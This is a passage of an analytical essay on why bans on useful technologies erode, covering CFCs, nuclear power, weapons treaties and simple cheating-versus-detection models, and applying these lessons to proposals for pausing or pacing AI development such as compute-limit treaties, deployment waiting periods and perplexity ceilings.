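|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | No |
| Nuclear power | Referendums, government phase-outs and costly safety rules | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | In some countries |
| Human challenge trials of Covid-19 vaccines | Caution among ethics boards and drug companies | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total | No |

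Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year, a thousandth of the possible benefit. Scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than fifty a year. Researchers tried to carry out two outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, but neither took place.

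In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease, which is quicker than waiting for them to catch it. Researchers ran at least sixty such trials between 1970 and 2018, so nobody had banned the method. AI Impacts thinks ethics boards are too cautious because people blame them for approving a trial that goes wrong but not for blocking one that would have saved lives.

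These studies belong to the *Resisted technological temptations project*, which looked for cases that might show restraint. Like Maas's list, the studies can show that restraint happens, but not how often.

### Were the technologies simply unattractive?

Sceptics object that people gave up many of these technologies because they weren't worth having. The batteries of the 1900s stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, which explains the decline of electric cars better than ideas about masculinity do. Teller's bomb would have been far larger than any military target required.

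AI Impacts accepts part of this objection. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the biggest reason to doubt its cases is that it isn't clear who would have captured the value. If geoengineering worked, the whole world would share trillions of dollars in benefits, but a large country acting alone might gain only about $10 billion a year. A drug company that finished its Covid vaccine two months earlier might not have earned much more from it. Some experts also doubt that challenge trials would have helped. One, quoted in Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, points out that Covid was so common in the United States that ordinary trials could go ahead with 30,000 to 40,000 people per vaccine.

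The objection is weaker for nuclear power, because some governments closed plants that were already running. Italy had closed its four plants by 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster. A later government put the cost of that decision at more than €50 billion and planned new reactors. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94 per cent of voters rejected them. Germany closed its last plants in 2023. The AI Impacts study cites an estimate that closing half of the German plants added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, was $0.2 billion a year.

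Resistance can also make a technology unattractive. American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build, largely because safety rules became stricter and often changed during construction. Companies then built fewer reactors and so had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Opposition therefore caused part of the price difference between nuclear power and its cheaper rivals, which someone looking only at today's prices might miss.

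A technology can be restrained without a ban. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, reports that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was associated with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. Such restraint can also weaken when priorities change. In June 2025 the World Bank ended its decades-old ban on financing nuclear energy, partly to help poorer countries meet growing demand for electricity, according to Slashdot's *World Bank Lifts Ban on Funding Nuclear Energy in Boost To Industry*.

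### The phase-out of CFCs

In 2010 Kelly wrote that the reduction in nuclear stockpiles was the only worldwide renunciation of a technology that seemed to be working. He overlooked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which every country had agreed to stop making by that year. Manufacturers had used CFCs as refrigerator coolants and spray-can propellants because the chemicals were cheap, stable and nonflammable.

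In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The protocol at first required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, but they later agreed to end nearly all use by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

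The CFC industry was unusually easy to regulate. According to *What does it take to ban a thing?*, an essay that draws on an earlier account of the phase-out, eighteen companies made most of the world's CFCs in the early 1980s. The American firm DuPont made about a quarter of them, but CFCs accounted for only 3 per cent of its sales. Boycotts had already reduced the market. DuPont opposed a ban until 1986, by which time it had developed substitutes. European governments resisted until their own companies had substitutes too.

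The essay concludes that companies oppose a ban while it would hurt their profits and support it once they can gain from it. This fits the order of events, but it leaves out how regulation affected the development of substitutes. The American ban on CFC spray cans encouraged companies to look for alternatives, and DuPont invested heavily in them once the danger was clear. Governments could therefore start restricting CFCs before a complete set of substitutes existed.

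The Montreal Protocol also gave countries two strong reasons to join:

1. **Trade rules.** Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the agreement, and later could not sell to them either. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to trade. Britain's ban on exporting machinery had the opposite effect, since it sent customers to Belgium.
2. **Money and time.** In 1990 rich members set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching in poorer countries, which also got about ten more years to comply. China and India joined only after this.

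Every country is now a member of the Montreal Protocol. The best-known breach came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists could detect and trace the emissions by measuring the atmosphere, because the gas eventually escapes into the air even if a factory hides its records.

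The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals clearly reduced both their use and the harm they did. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. But some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

The CFC phase-out disproves the claim that bans succeed only when nobody wants the technology, because CFCs were useful and profitable. But people wanted cold food and working spray cans, and did not much care which gas supplied them. A commenter on the essay asked whether any government had ever held back a hugely profitable technology that had no close substitute, and CFCs don't qualify because other gases could replace them.

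### What failure rate the evidence supports

None of these surveys provides a reliable failure rate for bans. Every ban on Kelly's chart had ended, and AI Impacts chose every case because it looked like restraint, so how the cases were selected largely determined each result. A reliable rate would require a list of bans compiled without regard to their outcomes, and the same test of failure applied to all of them.

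The failure rate depends heavily on how failure is defined. If a single serious breach counts as failure, most of the important bans in this history have failed. The bans on reproductive cloning and blinding lasers and the 1974 pause are among the few with no well-established breach. If a ban succeeds when it substantially reduces what people make, own or use, the agreements on CFCs, chemical weapons and landmines have all succeeded despite their breaches. These cases are not a random sample, so their success rate can't be applied to bans in general.

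The evidence supports the view that bans on useful technologies rarely achieve full compliance, but it does not show that most bans achieve nothing, and Kelly did not claim that. His claim that bans only postpone technologies is hard to test, because any ban still in force might end later. But a ban does not have to last forever if people lose interest in the technology first. Refrigerator makers have used other gases for decades, and few would go back to CFCs even if governments allowed it.

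## How a useful technology wears down a ban

The surveys do not give a reliable failure rate, but individual cases show much about how bans weaken. The table below compares the better-documented cases. It leaves out guns in Japan and printing in the Ottoman Empire because neither country clearly had the ban people commonly describe. "Parties needed" means those whose cooperation mattered, often far fewer than signed. The entries for value and visibility are rough judgements.

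| Ban | Value to users | Substitute | Visibility of a breach | Parties needed | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbows and bows, 1139 | High | Poor | High | All Christian rulers | None | Armies kept using them |
| British machinery exports, until 1843 | High | Foreign machines, often dearer | Low | One government | Customs searches | Smuggling, with some delay at first |
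| American encryption exports, 1990s | High | Foreign software | Low | One government | Export licences | Weaker products abroad for some years |
| Submarine attacks without warning, 1930 | High | Poor | High | The main naval powers | None | Collapsed within months of war |
| Bombing of cities, 1939 | High, or so air forces thought | Poor | High | Two or three governments | None | Britain and Germany held back for about eight months |
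| Chemical weapons, 1925 and 1993 | Low against protected troops, higher against others | Explosives and fire | High for use, low for stocks | All states with a chemical industry | Inspections since 1997 | Declared stocks destroyed, some serious breaches |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Uncertain | Nuclear and other weapons | Low | Dozens of states | None | Huge secret Soviet programme |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1970 | Very high | An ally's protection | Moderate | A few dozen capable states | Inspections | Slower spread, nine holders today |
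| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Guns and dazzlers | Moderate | A few advanced armies | None | No established breach |
| Antipersonnel landmines, 1997 | High on a long land border, lower elsewhere | Mines set off by vehicles or by remote control | Moderate | Most states with armies | Charities, no inspectors | Far fewer mines, but five members left |
| CFCs, 1987 | High | Other gases | High | A few large producers, later all countries | Air measurements and reports | Production nearly ended |
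| Some DNA experiments, 1974 | High to a few scientists | Other research | Moderate | One small research field | None | Everyone complied until the pause ended |
| Pregnancies from edited embryos | Low for most couples so far | Embryo screening | Low | Every country with suitable clinics | None | Three known births |

No single factor predicts whether a ban will hold. The submarine rules collapsed even though everyone could see breaches. The ban on blinding laser weapons has held without inspections, while Syria cheated on the chemical weapons ban despite them.

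Substitutes come closest to explaining the pattern, but they help some kinds of ban and weaken others. A refrigerator maker who can switch to another gas has little reason to break the ban on CFCs. An export control, however, is meant to keep something from foreigners. If they can buy a substitute elsewhere, the control achieves little and the exporter loses the sale.

### Routes of erosion

A ban often has to include exceptions to be adopted. Crootof (2015), the legal scholar who studied what successful weapons bans have in common, thinks the United States might have joined the landmine convention if the other governments had accepted certain exceptions. But an exception weakens a ban when it covers most cases, as happened when church lawyers allowed crossbows in just wars and every king thought his own war was just.

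Narrow wording leaves some harmful uses outside the rule from the start. Germany could defend releasing chlorine from cylinders because the declaration of 1899 mentioned only projectiles. Broad wording can discourage states from joining. Crootof suggests that more states might have ratified the balloon declaration of 1907 if it had not also covered similar new methods. Even good wording becomes harder to apply as weapons change. Crootof reports that all states technically obey the ban on expanding bullets but disagree about which modern bullets it covers. Trabucco, of the Centre for Military Studies in Copenhagen, treats the same ban as a sign of how fragile the laws of war are when enforcement is weak, while Scharre and Lamberth count it as a success on the battlefield.

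A secret breach damages a ban mostly after it is discovered, because the other parties must then decide whether to copy it, punish it or carry on as before. They do not always copy it. For example, when the United States and Britain learned of the Soviet germ weapons programme, they did not revive their own. An article in War on the Rocks argues that people often misunderstand how violations affect arms control agreements.

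Retaliation is more dangerous when each side believes the other started it, as Britain and Germany did when they bombed each other's cities in 1940. Morrow, who studied wars between states, concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". But Lamberth and Scharre say that democracies are somewhat more likely to keep a treaty after an opponent breaks it, because their domestic institutions make it harder to abandon.

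Rivals outside a ban can weaken it even if every member complies. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The treaty worked during the Cold War, but Scharre and Lamberth link its later collapse to the rise of other military powers. China had never joined, so it was free to build such missiles. When the United States left in 2019, it complained about China's missiles as well as a Russian breach.

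Knowledge leaks more easily than objects do, since a worker like Samuel Slater could carry the design of a spinning mill abroad in his head. It leaks more slowly when few people know the secret. Sandberg describes how the US government can order inventors to keep patents secret if publication would endanger national security. These orders seem to have kept inventions out of public use, and they reduced later work based on those inventions even after the government lifted the orders.

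As a technology spreads, users who lobby for repeal gain strength, just as Lancashire's machine-makers did once they had foreign customers to lose. Sandberg connects this to the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to influence early, but few people have heard of it then. By the time its harms are clear, an industry may depend on it.

Withdrawal is usually lawful, and it tends to happen when threats grow, as when Finland and its neighbours left the landmine convention. Russia and the West have lost several arms control agreements this way. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that governments had already abandoned three before Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process in 2023. The three were the 1987 missile treaty, a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, and a treaty allowing countries to fly unarmed observation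 aircraft over each other. A right to withdraw makes it safer to join a ban, but it also lets members leave when the ban matters most.

One of these routes often leads to another. Under Britain's ban on exporting machinery, for example, customers turned to Belgian rivals, and British machine-makers used the lost sales to argue for repeal.

### What scholars think makes a ban hold

Several scholars have used the historical record to work out which bans are likely to succeed. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, concentrates on six properties of the weapon itself:

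- Effectiveness probably matters most. States resist limits on weapons that can win a war, or that reach enemies nothing else can reach, as flamethrowers do in bunkers.
- Novelty has a mixed record. States accepted early limits on gas and bombing from balloons but resisted early limits on submarines and nuclear weapons.
- Deployment makes a ban harder, because armies do not like to give up weapons they have already bought and trained with.
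- Medical compatibility means that army doctors can treat the wounds in the usual way. States are more willing to ban weapons whose wounds doctors cannot treat like this, such as those that leave fragments invisible to X-rays.
- Disruptiveness is a weapon's power to upset the military or social order. Powerful people try to ban such weapons and nearly always fail.
- Notoriety can make even a useful and common weapon easier to ban, as the campaign against landmines showed.

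According to Crootof, a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering, cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, is not very effective, or does a job that other weapons can do. Her other four criteria concern the ban itself, which is more likely to succeed if it is clear and narrow, builds on an earlier rule, has public support, and attracts enough of the states that matter.

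She gives little weight to needless suffering, since campaigners allege it about nearly every weapon they want to ban. She finds that most failed bans covered extremely effective weapons that nothing else could replace. Her last criterion explains less than it seems to, because a ban that the states that matter already support has mostly succeeded.

Scharre and Lamberth, who build on both lists, reduce the question to whether a ban is desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on how horrible a weapon seems relative to its military value. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear limit, keep to it and check that others do too, which is easier if only a few states need to cooperate. Many governments wanted the submarine rules, which failed on feasibility because crews could hardly follow them. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban's legal status makes almost no difference. States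 at war have broken binding treaties, while the Australia Group, an informal arrangement to control exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, has generally worked.

Sandberg also looks at civilian technologies. He thinks a ban can work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment or its use is obvious, if few people want it, or if a single authority can decide and enforce the rule. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, have strong reasons to do so, and answer to many regulators.

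Online gambling shows how useful a single point of enforcement can be. In 2006 the US Congress stopped banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, without outlawing online gambling itself. Some people got round the rule, but it prevented a large market aimed at Americans from growing. Recreational drugs have no such bottleneck, and they remain widely available after decades of enforcement. Sandberg thinks the drug laws mainly reduced scientific research on the drugs. He concludes that even among the more successful cases, "none of the bans have been watertight".

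Watts treats a weapon's disruptiveness as a strong sign that a ban will fail, whereas Scharre and Lamberth treat it as one reason states may want a ban. Both can be right, depending on whom the weapon threatens. Britain wanted to abolish submarines because they endangered its naval supremacy, which gave weaker navies a good reason to keep them. The United States and the Soviet Union both stood to gain when they limited missile defences in 1972, because each feared the other might use them to escape retaliation.

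They also seem to disagree about how broad a ban should be. Crootof favours narrow bans, while Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans last better than rules with conditions. But a ban can be both narrow and complete, like the laser protocol. Scharre and Lamberth note that the landmine and cluster munition treaties read like total bans because their drafters put the exceptions in the definitions.

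All of these criteria deserve some caution. Crootof derived eight criteria from cases covering only nine kinds of weapon or warfare, so some would fit by chance. The scholars also relied on many of the same cases, so their agreement on effectiveness is weaker evidence than if each had studied different bans. Watts himself warns that politics, culture, timing and personalities may matter more than anything about the weapon.

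### A game between two rivals

A simple game shows how the temptation to cheat interacts with the chance of getting caught. In each round, two rivals decide whether to use a banned technology.

- If both abstain, each gets 3 points.
- If both use it, each gets 1 point.
- If one uses it secretly while the other abstains, the violator gets T points, where T is more than 3.

The other side detects each breach with probability q. Once it detects one, both sides use the technology forever. Each player also values later points less, so a point in the next round is worth 0.8 of a point now, a point in the round after that is worth 0.64, and so on.

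Now compare restraint with a single secret breach:

1. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3(0.8) + 3(0.8)² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15.
2. Permanent use by both is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.
3. A secret breach brings an immediate gain of T − 3.
4. If the other side detects it, the violator's future from the next round onward is worth 5 instead of 15. That loss of 10 starts one round later, so it counts as 8 now. The expected loss is therefore 8q.

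Restraint pays only if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, so 8q ≥ T − 3, or

q ≥ (T − 3)/8

A player who plans to cheat many times faces the same comparison in every round, so the threshold does not change. A detection rate of 1/4 is enough to deter cheating when T is 5, but the rate has to be 3/4 when T is 9. When T is above 11, cheating is the better choice even if the other side detects every breach.

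The result also depends on how much the players care about the future. With a discount factor of d instead of 0.8, the expected loss is 2qd/(1 − d). The table gives the detection rate needed for restraint.

| T | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| 9 | Impossible | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 13 | Impossible | Impossible | 5/9 |

A government that expects to lose a war soon has little reason to obey a rule for the sake of future benefits. Aneurin Bevan raised this problem about the submarine rules in 1935. It helps explain why rules that work in peacetime can fail in a desperate war even though every breach is visible.

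A low T makes a ban easier to keep. According to another article in War on the Rocks, some strategic arms control agreements rested partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability. If two countries can already destroy each other, hiding a few missiles would gain a cheater very little.

Even when the threshold is met, two rivals who both prefer the ban can end up without it because neither trusts the other. If abstaining while the other side cheats is worth less than 1 point, a player who expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too.

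### Why states do not simply inspect more

In the game, q is a fixed number, but governments can often raise it by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that governments often refuse because inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much as to make the inspected country unsafe. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

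In one model of an arms deal, one country might arm and another watches it. In each round, a secret weapons programme succeeds with probability λ, and a success immediately becomes public. If the programme has not yet succeeded, the other country detects it with probability τ. The chance of exposure in each round is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 0.1 and spies alone give a τ of 0.2, the chance is 0.28, and if inspectors raise τ to 0.6, it is 0.64. But inspectors may also improve the watching country's prospects in a war, and if they improve them too much, that country has a reason to abandon the deal and attack.

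Coe and Vaynman find this problem in negotiations between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust German disarmament without them. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

Their other main example is Iraq after the Gulf War. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. This explanation fits the years after 1995 better, because until then Iraq falsely denied ever having made biological weapons.

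### More than two parties

Bans become more fragile as the number of parties grows and as time passes. Suppose that each party complies in any given year with probability 0.98, regardless of what the others do. With 5 parties, the chance that all of them comply in a given year is 0.98⁵, or 0.90. With 50 parties, it is 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.36. Five parties also have only a 0.36 chance of getting through ten years without a breach, because they have 50 opportunities to cheat in that time.

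How much this matters depends on how many breaches a ban can survive. If a ban with 50 parties can tolerate up to three violators a year, its chance of surviving the year rises from 0.36 to 0.98. The chemical weapons ban survived Syria's breach partly because few other governments felt threatened enough to rearm with gas. The submarine rules were more fragile because a breach by one major navy gave its enemies a reason to respond.

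The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. Rivals copy each other, so breaches tend to cluster, and many members of a large treaty could not break it even if they wanted to. What matters is how many parties are able to cheat and likely to provoke others. Scharre and Lamberth think the United States and the Soviet Union could keep complicated missile treaties because only two countries had to agree, and because the limits applied to building and deploying weapons in peacetime, when the pressure to cheat was lower.

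### What the game leaves out

The game leaves out harm to the violator, such as gas blowing back over the user's own troops, as it did at Loos. Suppose using a weapon brings 9 points, but harm of this kind takes away 4. T then falls from 9 to 5, and the detection rate needed for restraint falls from 3/4 to 1/4.

Norms can also lower T, if leaders feel ashamed to use a weapon or officers refuse to. Unlike detection, they can restrain someone who is certain not to get caught. A ban may also strengthen the norm behind it. Crootof notes that many people credit the landmine convention with increasing the stigma against mines, and that military manuals now tend to describe biological weapons as forbidden because they are indiscriminate, without mentioning a treaty.

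Mistakes weaken a ban. If each round brings a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, restraint ends after 20 rounds on average, even if nobody ever cheats. Parties also gain less from complying, since the ban will probably collapse anyway. When T is 5, the chance that a breach triggers punishment must therefore be 0.35 to deter cheating, up from 0.25 without false alarms.

Players could protect themselves against mistakes by making the punishment temporary, but a shorter punishment deters less. If both sides used the technology for only three rounds after a breach and then returned to restraint, a T of 5 would require a detection rate of about 0.51, roughly double the original figure. Real governments are often more forgiving than the players in the game, which helps bans survive accidents but weakens the penalty for deliberate cheating.

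Finally, the game treats each country as a single player, so it leaves out domestic politics. A ban can be good for a country as a whole and still fail if the people it harms are better organised than those who benefit. Domestic politics can also keep a ban in place after it has stopped serving its purpose, if officials or protected industries depend on it.

### Does military value decide everything?

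Some writers think criteria other than effectiveness hardly matter. Crootof quotes a scholar of air warfare who wrote in 1928 that states restrict weapons more or less "in inverse proportion" to their effectiveness. The best evidence for this view is that nearly every country has renounced gas, while the countries that have nuclear weapons refuse to give them up, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible.

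Gas is harder to interpret because scholars disagree about how useful it is. Watts thinks it never did much more than frighten or briefly delay an enemy, so states gave up little by banning it. Crootof thinks that gas has proved useful in many situations and that its ban is still one of the most effective in existence. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas forces soldiers into masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. They conclude that many more states would use gas if military value were the only consideration.

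The usefulness of gas depends on the target, which reconciles some of the evidence. The attacks on Ethiopia, China and Iran fit the value theory because few of the victims had protection. American restraint in the Pacific weakens the theory but does not refute it, because flamethrowers were a partial substitute for gas there.

Nuclear weapons are also a problem for the theory. It explains why abolition has failed, but not why dozens of countries that could probably have built a bomb never did. A defender might reply that the bomb was not worth it to them once they had counted sanctions, lost alliances and their neighbours' reactions. That may be true, but those consequences come largely from other countries' efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If "value" includes the effects of the ban itself, the theory no longer shows that bans are powerless.

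The value of a weapon also depends on who else has it. Ten hidden nuclear bombs would give a country enormous power if nobody else had any, but much less if its rivals had thousands. In the game, abolition would therefore raise T, perhaps so far that no inspection system would be good enough. Non-proliferation keeps T lower because it leaves the existing arsenals in place.

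## What this history implies for restricting AI research

Proposals to restrict AI research range from a two-week wait inside one company to a worldwide ban with inspectors. Many aim to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, because their supporters fear people would lose control of it. Such a ban would be much more tempting to break than the bans on landmines or CFCs, because companies expect enormous profits from better AI and governments expect military power.

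### From a pause letter to a draft treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to pause, but it did not describe inspections or penalties.

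In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a second statement. They wanted governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This too would be a moratorium, but meeting its conditions could take decades.

That November Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out how a prohibition could work. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. Their draft treaty would mainly limit training compute, the amount of calculation used to create a model, which they count in arithmetic operations:

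- Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model.
- Anyone using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training runs would need no permission.

The upper limit is low by recent standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly four times as much to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another as large as R1.

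Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so the treaty's members would check compliance by controlling the chips:

1. Governments find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers.
2. They track new chips from the factories that make them.
3. Owners move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia model, to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
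4. Inspectors at these sites check whether the chips are running finished models or training new ones.

The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. Officials would enforce this partly by interviewing researchers. The United States and China would lead the coalition and press other countries to join, using sanctions if necessary. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would sacrifice useful technology and America's lead in AI, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

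An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that during training. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much somebody could do with unmonitored chips.

| Unmonitored chips | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster of 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 linked clusters of 16 | 4 hours | 18 days |

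One small cluster could pass the treaty's lower limit in under three weeks without inspectors seeing it, but it could hardly reach the upper limit. A hundred clusters, costing about $50 million in total, could reach the upper limit quickly if they worked together perfectly. Slow connections between sites would make this harder, so the treaty's effectiveness depends partly on how difficult it is to train one model across many sites.

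### What the companies offer

People inside the AI companies have mostly asked for less than a ban. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement first published in July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted the option of a slowdown but did not call for an immediate one.

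Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

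Amodei wants laws that require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The laws would let the government block a company from releasing, training or internally using a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have followed the new rules.

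His most unusual proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. This would be a temporary use ban, since the company could own the model and use it for other work in the meantime.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends to competition and pressure from investors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the new plan to slowing down to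 85.

If companies had to wait before using a new AI model, an auditor could check compliance without receiving the model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the company file a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. The waiting period starts on the filing date, and the auditor can later compare the filed hash with that of the model in use. This would expose a company that started using a filed model too early, but someone with access to the company's computers would still have to look for models it had never filed.

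On the same day that Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to a ceiling. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

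### A limit that developers could game

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁p₂…pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

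One advantage of limiting perplexity rather than training compute is that the limit would also account for better training methods. If someone finds a way to train better models with the same amount of compute, those models should have lower perplexity.

But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers could game the measure. They suggest that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose one word in a hundred contains a Z, and a developer trains the model above to give each of those words a probability of one in a million. Its perplexity rises from 4 to about 4.5, but it is nearly as useful as before. A developer could use such tricks to stay on the permitted side of a limit.

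Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist who proposed the measure, had already named four other problems. Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and do not correspond to particular dangers. They don't reflect improvements made after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. And nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be useful alongside other measures.

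### How much time the delays would buy

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 6 per cent of its length, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods with their existing models during the delay, and can presumably use those methods when pretraining starts in January. Lifland thinks the model slightly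 underestimates the delay's effect.

A waiting period should delay progress more because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping with research later, so its successor also arrives later. The table gives the project's median estimates for two milestones and an estimate for superintelligence from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

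| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because researchers keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The figures also assume that the rule lasts throughout the period of rapid progress, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain.

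Anthropic's delay may look more successful if judged by the harm it prevents rather than by time. Amodei says the company moved more people to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. If the delay postpones its progress by only a few days, Anthropic gained weeks of extra security work without weakening its position much. But a company can accept such a delay because it gives up so little, and it may not be able to accept one long enough to solve the hardest safety problems.

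Lifland thinks those problems will take many years to solve. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. He would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

### How a ban on AI research could erode

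The value of the technology would put the most pressure on a ban. Erdil and Besiroglu considered whether AI that could do most human work might make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. After ten years, an economy growing at 3 per cent a year is about a third larger, while one growing at 30 per cent is nearly fourteen times as large. Sanctions would probably not deter a government that expected cheating to bring anything like this growth, and in the repeated game such a large gain can make cheating worthwhile even if detection is certain.

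AI's military uses give governments a second temptation to evade restrictions and make inspection harder. Governments may keep AI chips in secret military data centres and refuse to let a rival's inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman found the same reluctance in earlier arms control.

A ban would need many participants, though the number would vary by stage. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but failed to restrain the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

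Chips could also end up outside the system. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the controls. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for investigators to follow. Governments might also stockpile chips before a ban took effect. Amodei supports three American bills on chip controls, one of which would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location.

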